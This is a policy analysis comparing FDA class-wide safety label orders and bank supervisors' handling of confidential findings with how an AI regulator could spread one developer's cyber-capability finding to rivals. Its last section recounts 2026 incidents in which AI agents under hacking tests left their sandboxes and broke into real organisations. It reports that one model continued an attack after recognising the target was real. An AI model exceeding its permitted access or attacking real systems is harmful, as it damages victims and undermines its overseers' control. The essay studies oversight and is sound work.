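Drug makers compete for the same patients, much as frontier developers compete for the same customers, so they have more to lose by sharing a safety finding than power companies do by sharing a warning about cracked nozzles. Even so, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly applies a finding about one company's drug to rival companies' drugs. It usually does this by changing the label, the official text that tells doctors and patients how to use a drug and what harm it can do. The most serious warnings appear in a black-bordered box at the top.

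Until 2007 the FDA could only ask a company to change a prescription drug's label, and the agency's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013) describes the negotiations as often protracted. If the company refused, officials could publicise the risk, take action over a misleading label, or start to withdraw approval, which would also take the drug away from patients it was helping. Congress then added section 505(o)(4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA order a label change.

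### From new information to an order

The process begins with "new safety information", which generally means evidence of a serious risk that the FDA has learned of since it approved the drug. The evidence can come from trials, reports of side effects, published research or other scientific data, and a new analysis of old trials also counts.

FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft revision of the 2013 guidance, sets out the next steps:

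| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The FDA writes to every affected company | All letters go out on the same day |
| Each company proposes new label text or explains in a rebuttal why it needs none | 30 days from the letter |
| The FDA and the company discuss any disagreement | 30 days from the reply, unless the FDA extends it |
| The FDA approves the text, accepts the rebuttal or issues an order | 15 days after the discussion ends |
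| The company submits the ordered text | 15 days, or 5 days if it appeals instead |

Without an extension or appeal, this takes at most 90 days. A company that doesn't reply in time loses its right to the discussion, and the FDA can issue an order immediately. A company that defies an order can be fined up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding. It also cannot legally ship the drug across state lines, which is a much stronger threat than the fine.

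The FDA rarely needs to order a label change. The FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists about 70 orders between July 2008 and March 2026, only six of them since the start of 2018. In the Federal Register, the agency estimated that 36 companies a year would submit a rebuttal and 351 would post new labels.

FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes Under Section 505(o)(4) of the FD&C Act* (2019), an internal manual, sets extra rules for findings that affect a whole class of drugs. Each letter must name the class and explain why the information applies to all of it. The final wording is the same for every drug unless there is a good scientific reason for a difference. The FDA also generally approves new drugs in the class with labels that already reflect the finding.

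A company can argue that the change is unwarranted for its own drug, and if the FDA agrees, it exempts that company and continues with the rest. One company's refusal also cannot hold up the others. On 2 June 2010, the FDA issued orders to both GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca over rival asthma inhalers. Coordinating so many companies is difficult, however. *With New Power, New Problems*, a trade press report from Pink Sheet, described large class-wide changes as one of the agency's biggest difficulties under the new law.

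### What the other makers learn

The FDA can rely on one maker's confidential data when it writes to the others, as the pesticide regulator relied on Monsanto's. Under the 2013 guidance, each letter was to name the source of the new information, and the FDA planned to publish letters that went to more than one company. Under the more protective 2025 draft, the letter omits the source if it is another company's confidential commercial information, and the FDA publishes such letters only at its discretion.

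Staff also prepare a "representative letter", a template for writing to other companies in the class. It keeps the description of the risk and the new label text but removes the names of the first company and its drug. Title 21 of the U.S. Code separately forbids revealing trade-secret methods or processes that a company submitted for a drug's approval, except within the department and to courts or Congress.

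A receiving company may therefore learn what the risk is, what its label must say and why the finding applies to its drug, without seeing the underlying study. That is enough information for the company to comply, but it would have difficulty writing a good rebuttal. The problem would be worse for Developer B, because delaying a model is a much greater burden than adding a paragraph to a label. B would at least need to know what evidence about its own model would change the regulator's mind.

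### The antidepressant warning of 2004

The FDA's class warning for antidepressants began with one drug, paroxetine. In 2003 its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, gave regulators an analysis of its own trials in children that suggested the drug increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The FDA then asked the makers of other antidepressants to search their trials in a similar way.

The companies had recorded these events inconsistently. Some had filed suicidal behaviour under vague terms such as "emotional lability", while others had labelled minor injuries as suicide attempts. The FDA therefore had Columbia University assemble specialists, who reclassified the events using one set of definitions without knowing which patients had taken the drug.

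The agency then pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

Pooling was essential because the trials averaged only about 180 patients. With 90 patients in each group, those rates would produce about four cases on the drug and two on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company looking only at its own results could honestly have seen nothing alarming.

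In September 2004 the FDA's outside advisers concluded that the increased risk applied to all nine drugs. They wanted the warning on every other antidepressant, including those nobody had tested in children, because the data were not good enough to exclude any of them. They voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning but opposed banning the drugs for children, because some children needed them. In October the FDA told manufacturers to add the boxed warning to all antidepressants. In 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25, after a much larger set of adult trials showed a smaller increase in risk in that age group and none in older adults.

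Researchers still disagree about whether the warning did more good than harm. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2014 that, two years after the warning, antidepressant use among adolescents in 11 US health plans was 31% below the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a sign of suicide attempts, were about 22% higher, but deaths by suicide did not change. Catherine Barber and colleagues replied in the same journal that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other data showed no rise. In a 2024 review in *Health Affairs*, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the warning had reduced treatment and probably increased suicides among young people. Their evidence that it reduced treatment is stronger than their evidence that it increased suicides, because many other things affected young people's mental health in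 those years and no study could assign the warning at random.

A class-wide warning can change behaviour far beyond its instructions. The FDA told doctors to watch young patients closely, and some doctors apparently stopped diagnosing or treating depression instead. A public notice about AI models' hacking ability could similarly lead hospitals or power companies to drop AI tools that help them repair their software.

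### Cerivastatin and rofecoxib

Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in August 2001 after reports linked it to 31 US deaths from severe muscle breakdown. All statins, the class cerivastatin belongs to, block the same enzyme and can damage muscle. But FDA researchers calculated in 2002 that doctors had reported about 3.2 deaths from muscle breakdown per million prescriptions of cerivastatin and no more than 0.2 for any other statin. Doctors don't report every death, but uneven reporting could hardly explain so large a difference. The other statins stayed on sale with warnings about muscle damage.

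Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in September 2004. In a trial with about 1,300 patients in each group, 46 people on the drug and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Rofecoxib blocks an enzyme called COX-2, and one theory was that this also makes blood clot more easily. Two other drugs, celecoxib and valdecoxib, were designed to work the same way, and within months trials of each also pointed to a danger.

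In April 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib, which could also cause severe skin reactions. It let celecoxib stay on sale with a boxed warning and asked for a similar warning on older prescription painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen. It included these older drugs largely as a precaution, since they block COX-2 less selectively and most had never been through a long trial against placebo. In 2016 a trial with about 24,000 arthritis patients found moderate doses of celecoxib no more dangerous to the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen, which gave the FDA's decision some support.

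### The test for a class effect

The FDA's rules require an explanation for treating drugs as a class but don't provide a formula for deciding when to do so. In the three cases, the agency seems to have relied to varying degrees on a shared mechanism, comparable data from several drugs, and precaution.

| Case | Shared mechanism | Data from several drugs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Partial, as the nine drugs work in several ways | 24 pooled trials | Warning on all, including untested drugs |
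| Cerivastatin | Strong | Death reports showed one drug to be far worse | One withdrawal |
| Painkillers | Strong for three drugs, weaker for the rest | Good for three drugs, poor for most others | Two withdrawals and a warning on the rest |

A shared mechanism was neither necessary nor sufficient for the FDA to extend a safety finding to a class. The antidepressants received a common warning although they act on the brain in different ways, and the other statins stayed on the market although they work the same way as cerivastatin. Comparable data mattered more. Where data were missing, drugs that regulators suspected mainly by association received a warning as a precaution, but each drug that left the market did so because of evidence about that drug.

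### Applying the test to A, B and C

For AI models, the closest equivalent to a shared drug mechanism is a shared way of acquiring a skill. Suppose A's model learned to break into hardened systems after brief training on public security tasks. Most of that ability probably came from general programming and planning skills, which B's and C's models likely have too. If A needed a huge private collection of attacks, the capability came more from A's data than from anything common to models of that size. A could tell the regulator which case is closer to the truth without handing over the training data.

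This explanation should count for less than test results from several models. An AI safety institute could apply A's method to, say, six models of similar scale from other developers, scoring them all by the same rules, as the Columbia group did with the trial records. If the institute starts with no view about how common the capability is, and finds it in *k* of *n* models, a simple estimate of the chance that the next similar model has it is

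(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

Five positive results out of six would give an estimate of 75%, and one out of six would give 25%. Either figure could be the starting point for the earlier retest calculation. The estimate is rough because models are not random draws from a population. If the institute had to use open-weight models and they failed, B's stronger model might still succeed.

The institute should record both whether each model crosses a threshold and how well it performs. A's model might succeed in half its attempts and the others in one out of fifty. All of them would have the capability in the sense that all statins can damage muscle, but A's model would need much stricter treatment.

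The regulator could be justified in ordering B and C to retest as a precaution before the institute has finished, and it could use the FDA's procedure to do so. It would define the class, perhaps as models above a certain level of computing power with further training in programming, and presume every member has the capability. B could leave the class by submitting results from a sufficiently strong test that did not find the capability, and C's next model would enter it automatically.

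The regulator would need to shorten the FDA's timetable. If it wrote to B on 1 March and B resisted at every step, B could have until 30 May to comply with an order, a month after its planned release. The FDA can take that long over drug labels because it assesses each drug before sale and is usually correcting a label already in use.

### What a label cannot do

A warning label informs people but leaves the product on sale. That works when a doctor wants to protect the patient and can weigh the danger against the benefit. It does little to stop someone who wants to use B's model to attack a hospital, and it might even attract such a person. The FDA's way of extending a finding to rivals' products is therefore useful for AI, but the remedy would have to be a retest, tighter access or a delay.

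The FDA can also publish its warnings because knowing about a side effect seldom helps anyone cause harm. An exception was the original label of OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, which warned patients not to crush the tablets because this would release a dangerous dose at once. In 2003 the US General Accounting Office reported that this warning may have shown drug abusers how to misuse the tablets. Disclosing A's elicitation method would always carry that kind of risk, so the notice to B and C drafted earlier leaves it out.

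## How bank supervisors use confidential findings

Unlike the FDA, bank supervisors cannot publish most of their findings, because news of a serious weakness could lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. They still pass lessons from one bank to others. In the United States, three federal agencies do most of the supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other banks. Their examiners can read a bank's internal records and question its staff, and at the largest banks some examiners work on site all year.

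### Who owns a finding

Most of what passes between a bank and its examiners is "confidential supervisory information". The Federal Reserve's definition, in eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, covers examination reports, supervisory letters and anything derived from them, even a paragraph in the bank's own files that would reveal an examiner's conclusion. The Federal Reserve's Board owns all of this information. A bank may show it to its own staff, affiliates, lawyers and auditors, and to contractors who agree in writing to protect it. The bank would need written permission from the Board's general counsel to show it to a rival bank.

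The OCC's rule is similar. Part 309 of the FDIC's regulations generally requires a bank to apply in writing and show good cause before sharing findings with outsiders. The FDIC answers within 20 working days, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*.

OCC (2026), a proposal to revise the agency's rules, gives the example of a business plan that a bank writes for its own purposes. The copy on the bank's computers is not confidential supervisory information, but the copy that the bank gives its examiners is. Under a similar AI law, Developer A could still tell Developer B about its own cyber test, but not what the regulator's examiners had concluded from it.

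The penalties for leaking confidential findings are less certain than who owns them. The OCC's current rule warns that unauthorised disclosure may fall under the federal law against stealing government property. The maximum sentence, according to an OCC table, is ten years in prison, or one year if the property is worth no more than $1,000. The Federal Reserve's provisions on confidential information have no similar warning. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2020, the Justice Department has held that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value to the agency holding it. The OCC now proposes to drop its warning, partly because it discourages banks from making lawful disclosures. If Congress wanted criminal penalties for leaking A's method, it should therefore create a specific offence.

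### The examination privilege

In a lawsuit, the bank examination privilege, which courts developed, lets an agency withhold its examiners' opinions and recommendations and the bank's replies to them. The D.C. Circuit explained in 1992 that supervision depends on a frank and continuing exchange between the agency and the bank. The privilege generally does not cover plain facts, and a judge can override it for a good enough reason. It belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it.

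Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act keeps examination reports from the public. Unlike Exemption 4, it doesn't require a company to show that its information is commercial and confidential.

Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank can give its supervisor a privileged memo from its lawyers without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. Under 12 U.S.C. 1821(t), a banking agency can pass privileged material to another federal agency without waiving the privilege. An AI regulator would benefit from equivalents of both. A's lawyers will probably write about the finding as soon as they hear of it, and without the first, they might keep the memo from the regulator because sharing it could let a plaintiff demand it too.

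### One question for many banks

Examiners discuss a bank's own weaknesses with it but do not normally show it a rival's report. To find out whether a weakness is common, they can examine many banks on the same question at about the same time, in what is called a horizontal review. Each bank then receives a letter about its own weaknesses. The Federal Reserve calls the more serious ones "matters requiring attention" or, if they are urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention", and expects the bank to fix them by a deadline. The agencies can publish the general lessons in a summary or send them to the whole industry as guidance.

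The agencies also share findings with each other. The Federal Reserve can send them to the OCC, the FDIC, the consumer finance bureau and state bank supervisors without waiting for a request. Most other agencies must apply in writing, explain why they cannot get the information elsewhere, and promise to keep it confidential. A separate rule covers foreign bank supervisors. In 2008, supervisors from the United States and four European countries compared how large financial firms had managed their risks during the previous year's market turmoil. They published what distinguished the more successful firms without linking practices to named firms.

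The mortgage foreclosure scandal of 2010 shows the whole sequence. In many states, a lender had to give the court a sworn statement about the loan before repossessing a home. In a lawsuit, an employee of GMAC Mortgage admitted signing thousands of these statements a month without checking them. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and similar admissions soon emerged at other companies.

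In the last three months of 2010, federal examiners visited 14 mortgage companies and reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files. In April 2011 the agencies published a joint report of their findings, which included weak oversight of document preparation and of outside law firms. The report listed the 14 companies but described the weaknesses collectively. The agencies also issued public orders against each company. On 30 June the OCC sent guidance to all national banks and told those that serviced mortgages to assess their own practices by the end of September.

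The guidance came just over nine months after GMAC's announcement. At that pace, if A made its finding on 1 March, guidance would reach B in December, seven months after B's planned release. The first step was much quicker, with examiners inside other companies within about three months. But lawyers defending homeowners had uncovered the problem after examiners missed it. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the agencies had rarely examined foreclosure work because they considered it low-risk.

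### A horizontal review of frontier developers

An AI regulator with similar powers could write to A, B and C on the same day, asking each how it elicited cyber capabilities, whether it used further training, and how much staff time it spent. Because A would receive the same letter, B and C could not tell from it where the concern had started. The regulator could then tell B privately that its testing was weaker than that of its peers and require a stronger retest.

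But anonymity would be harder to preserve than in banking, because there are more than 4,000 insured banks in the United States and only a handful of frontier developers. The OCC lets people publish statistics based on its findings only if readers could not combine them with other public information to learn about a particular company. Its 2026 proposal would also allow "an anonymized anecdote" that meets a similar test. A sentence about "a current frontier model" that breaks into hardened systems might fail that test, especially if A had just delayed a release. The regulator would do better to protect A's method and accept that B may guess A's name.

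### What secrecy hid at Silicon Valley Bank

Confidentiality also protects supervisors from criticism. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and published the results seven weeks later, along with examination letters and ratings that it normally keeps confidential.

The documents showed that examiners had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. In November 2021 they sent it six findings about how it managed its supply of cash, including its plan for raising money in an emergency, but they continued to rate this area as satisfactory. By the time it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had also planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they could. The review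 concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find.

In July 2023 the federal agencies reminded all banks to keep several sources of emergency funding and test them regularly. A warning based on the 2021 findings could have reached other banks much earlier without naming Silicon Valley Bank.

Publishing the findings in 2021 might have started the withdrawals sooner, because most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit. But officials could have given the findings to someone outside the chain of command who could ask why the bank had not acted. The 2023 review disclosed more than usual, and the Federal Reserve itself decided what to release. Banking law provides one safeguard that does not depend on the supervisor's goodwill. The agency's inspector general must investigate when a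 bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. An AI law could similarly require an independent review whenever a model caused serious harm with a capability the regulator already knew about.

### The rule changes of 2026

The banking agencies have begun to reconsider how much secrecy they need. The OCC accepts that its current rules hinder accountability by withholding information the public needs to understand how the agency supervises banks. It proposes to release records at least 25 years old on request, unless an exemption applies and there is good cause to withhold them. Under such a rule, the letters sent to Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 would qualify in 2046. AI findings should become safe to release much sooner, perhaps within a few years, once newer models have surpassed the ones examiners tested and the owners of vulnerable software have fixed it.

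Most of the proposed changes would help banks do business. The OCC would let a bank share findings without prior approval in six situations, including when it shares them with contractors, candidates for senior jobs and up to three possible merger partners. Trade associations that signed a confidentiality agreement could receive anonymised findings to publish in aggregate or to use in work on their members' behalf, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. A comparable rule for AI would let B pass an examiner's criticism of its tests to the Frontier Model Forum, which could warn other members without naming B.

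The FDIC proposed similar changes in June. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had argued in January that broad secrecy can prevent banks from coordinating and sharing information about risks. Senator Bill Hagerty wanted the agencies to let banks show findings to members of Congress in confidence, which would make it harder for supervisors to hide their own mistakes.

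In August, the OCC and FDIC also adopted rules that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The narrower focus might help supervisors press harder on the problems that matter most, which they failed to do at Silicon Valley Bank. Under a similar rule for AI, examiners might have to ignore A's finding unless the rule counted a dangerous capability as material before it had caused any loss.

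The agencies have also become more careful about what they take away from a bank. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had broken into its email system and exposed sensitive information about banks' finances. In July 2026 the three agencies announced that examiners could read the most sensitive material, such as diagrams of a bank's network, on site or through the bank's own systems. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* notes that a bank still can't refuse to show examiners the material, and that examiners can keep a copy if their superiors approve. The agencies also promised to tell banks about any material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents this.

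This treatment would suit A's elicitation method. An examiner could study the method at A's offices and write down only what kind of elicitation it is. But if the regulator wanted to use the exact method on B's model, someone would have to take A's training tasks and tools to B, so on-site reading would reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it.

### What an AI regulator would need

Resident examiners would speed up A's case the most. An examiner at A could learn of the finding on 1 March, before A's lawyers had decided whether the law required a report. The regulator would also need legal ownership of its examiners' conclusions and a legal privilege to protect them. Otherwise, companies might use the conclusions in advertising, and plaintiffs might demand them in lawsuits. The regulator should not own A's test results, because A would then need its permission to warn B.

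None of this would help much without authority over every developer. A bank can't escape federal supervision by declining to cooperate, whereas the AI safety institutes need companies' consent to test their models. A US regulator would also need a way to reach a foreign developer such as C, perhaps by requiring an examination as a condition of serving American customers.

Authority alone is not enough, since the Federal Reserve had ample authority over Silicon Valley Bank. The regulator would also need examiners who could tell a strong elicitation effort from a weak one, and a rule that would automatically restrict B's release if B missed its retest deadline.

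### Private evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic has compared its plan for resident evaluators to the use of resident examiners in banking. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic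 may ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

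| | Bank examiners | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Federal law | Agreement with the company |
| Companies covered | Every insured bank | Those that volunteer |
| Findings | Usually secret | Often public, with some information removed |
| Power to require changes | Yes | No |
| Special legal privilege | Yes | No |

Developers might withhold documents from evaluators because sharing them could waive legal privilege. If Anthropic showed METR a lawyer's memo about a dangerous capability, a court might decide that the memo was no longer privileged, because the banking statute protects only disclosures to supervisors. The small number of evaluators is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.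 He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners: they can tell the public what they found. If METR worked at Developer A, it might be able to report that A's standard tests had missed a serious cyber capability. Developers B and C could then read the warning, but METR could not make either of them retest.

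METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may notice that one company's tests omit a step that mattered at the other. A bank examiner who noticed such a gap could demand that the bank correct it. METR would probably need permission from the company whose unpublished method includes the step, and agreement from the company missing it to run the test. Both companies could agree to this in advance, before either knew whose model the first finding would concern.

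## How the 2026 test-agent incidents came to light at one developer after another

The summer of 2026 is a rough test of whether one developer's discovery reaches the others without such an agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each learned that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. Their accounts came out over about two months, and some explain what prompted the company to investigate.

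### Dates and delays

The first incident came to light through its victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the company's servers and reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had come from one of its own tests.

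| Company | Intrusion | Company learns of it | Public | Time to learn | Time from learning to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (victim) | 11–13 July | By 16 July | 16 July | Days | Days |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | About a week | 1 day |
| Anthropic | April onwards | 23–24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | About a week |
| Meta | Not public | Late July or earlier | 5 August | Unknown | At least 5 days |
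| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | 2 to 3 months | About 7 weeks |

The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's August technical report, and the Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The date given for when Meta learned of its incident is less certain because it relies on a statement by Irregular, a security-testing contractor. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July.

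Irregular ran the tests in which the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents occurred, and it attributes all three disclosures to the same underlying problem, so the table doesn't show five companies discovering the same danger independently. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also connects Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI describes the test involved as internal. On 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery, OpenAI reported a separate incident that did involve Irregular.

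### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach for three days before it suspected its own models. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in one of the company's tests, but they saw no connection to the breach.

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared details and connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

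Hugging Face's public notice led OpenAI to check whether it was a victim, and OpenAI needed the matching credentials to realise that it was the source. A vague warning about a capability could mislead a developer in a similar way. If a regulator tells Developer B only that "a current frontier model" can break into hardened systems, B may assume the warning is about another developer's model and tighten its defences instead of retesting its own model.

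OpenAI's staff had also seen earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, staff traced other suspicious activity to the same kind of hacking test and advised that the test could continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the agents' behaviour was. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

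### What prompted the other reviews

Of the other three developers, only Anthropic clearly attributes its review to a rival's publication, OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Anthropic began the review on 23 July. Its staff searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet when it should not have. They found the first suspicious records that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation.

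OpenAI's announcement probably helped bring Anthropic's incidents to light. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so without Anthropic's review those breaches might have stayed unknown for much longer. Anthropic also urged other developers to search their own records.

Irregular told Google privately about the incidents at the end of July, The Irish Times reports. The warning may well have started with Anthropic, which says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the fault in Irregular's tests until Anthropic's review found it. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes working on the problem with one customer, then disabling the test and reviewing its logs. If that customer was Anthropic, as seems likely, its discovery reached Google within about four days. The Irish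 Times says Irregular warned Google after learning about the Hugging Face breach, and both explanations could be true.

It is unclear what prompted Meta's review. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported the incident, citing unnamed sources, and Meta then confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta compared the incident to those at other companies and said it was investigating, but did not say why it had looked. It could have heard from Irregular, followed Anthropic's example or found the incident on its own. On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company when it had first detected the intrusion and whether it had told any federal agency.

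Google publicly confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them, so the press plainly affected the timing. Google had already made sure that the three companies knew, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that it had notified unnamed authorities. Google said it had seen no need for a public announcement because its model had done no damage and, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), because its safety checks had worked.

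Google's position is easier to defend than hiding the breaches from the victims would have been, but its silence kept potentially useful information from other developers. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases after identifying the companies as real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising in its written reasoning that the target was real, while a newer Anthropic model stopped. These were not controlled experiments, as Anthropic points out about its own cases. Still, rival companies' models had run into the same fault in the same contractor's tests, and comparing the cases might have helped developers learn what makes a model stop.

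### Irregular as a go-between

Irregular came close to being the shared auditor that could carry Developer A's method to Developer B. It already worked for several developers, so it could warn them quickly without setting up a new channel. It also didn't need to reveal anyone's secrets, because the fault lay in its own tests.

A capability finding would put a contractor in a harder position. If Irregular discovered that A's model could break into hardened systems, the finding would belong to A, which pays for the testing and would probably have a contract that keeps the results confidential. Even when Irregular itself was at fault, it delayed its public account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes.

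That account was online by mid-August, about a month before Google confirmed anything. A reader could reasonably have concluded from it that every affected developer had already spoken. A contractor that depends on developers for its income can therefore pass on information quickly in private and still be a poor source for regulators and the public.

Irregular wants clearer arrangements for sharing information across organisations. It says companies should agree in advance how to share detailed evidence, such as records of what a model did in a test.

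### The official channels

The Frontier Model Forum seems well placed to pass on warnings in a case like this, because all four developers belong to it. Neither Anthropic's post nor Irregular's mentions a warning passed on by the Forum, CAISI or UK AISI. OpenAI's July announcement mentions UK AISI only for its test results. These omissions are weak evidence that the three bodies played no part, since companies might leave a confidential warning out of a public post.

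The Hugging Face breach was also a poor test of the Forum, because OpenAI published one day after making the connection and a private message could have reached Anthropic only slightly sooner. Anthropic's discovery would have been a better test. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and published on 30 July, and other developers might still have been using the same faulty tests between those dates. A warning through the Forum on 24 July could have reached Google and Meta before Irregular heard from Anthropic on 27 July. It is not publicly known whether anyone sent one.

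### Telling the Australian government

OpenAI took much longer to warn the Australian government about a breach by one of its agents than to tell the public about the Hugging Face incident. In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government correspondence. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

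| Step | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 84 |
| Services Australia's staff read the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | About 19 September | 93 |
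| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 98 |

Much of the first delay is excusable. OpenAI found the breach during a search of old records that it began after the Hugging Face incident. That search covered billions of runs, while Anthropic's covered fewer than 150,000. Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government had noticed the breach when it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it.

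The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's blog *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises the company's statement.

OpenAI had acted much faster when it had an established routine to follow. On 5 July its staff investigated compromised software in the company's test system, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Security teams often send such reports to software makers, but telling a foreign government that an AI agent has broken into its website is unusual, embarrassing and likely to involve lawyers. A fixed deadline for a short first report would help, with the details to follow. The reporting laws already discussed would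 have to apply to a wider range of incidents to cover such a case.

The government also lost time after it received the warning. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Staff took several days to confirm the problem and pass it up. Australia had an AI Safety Institute that could probably have understood the message at once, but the institute did not hear about it for nine days. A regulator that expects urgent capability reports should give developers a named contact who is on duty at all hours, and should practise using the channel before an urgent report arrives.

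### Why Developer A's finding would be harder to pass on

OpenAI could warn every developer by publishing a short description of what its agents had done, because the description was useful without the technical details. Anthropic, for example, could search its own records without knowing how the agents had done it. OpenAI withheld further details of the incident and the software flaws until it had investigated more fully, then released a technical report on 26 August.

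The useful part of A's finding is the method that brought out the capability. Suppose A published a similarly general statement on 1 March and B reacted as quickly as Anthropic did. B would start searching its records on 3 March and finish the next day, almost two months before its planned release. But it would probably find nothing, because B's model has never shown the capability in a test.

A's finding also has no victim. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI discovered its own role, and Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly have expected the connection to stay secret. If A said nothing about a result from its own laboratory, nobody outside the company would have a reason to ask. The Google case suggests that a company may keep quiet even when outsiders know, if it considers the matter closed.

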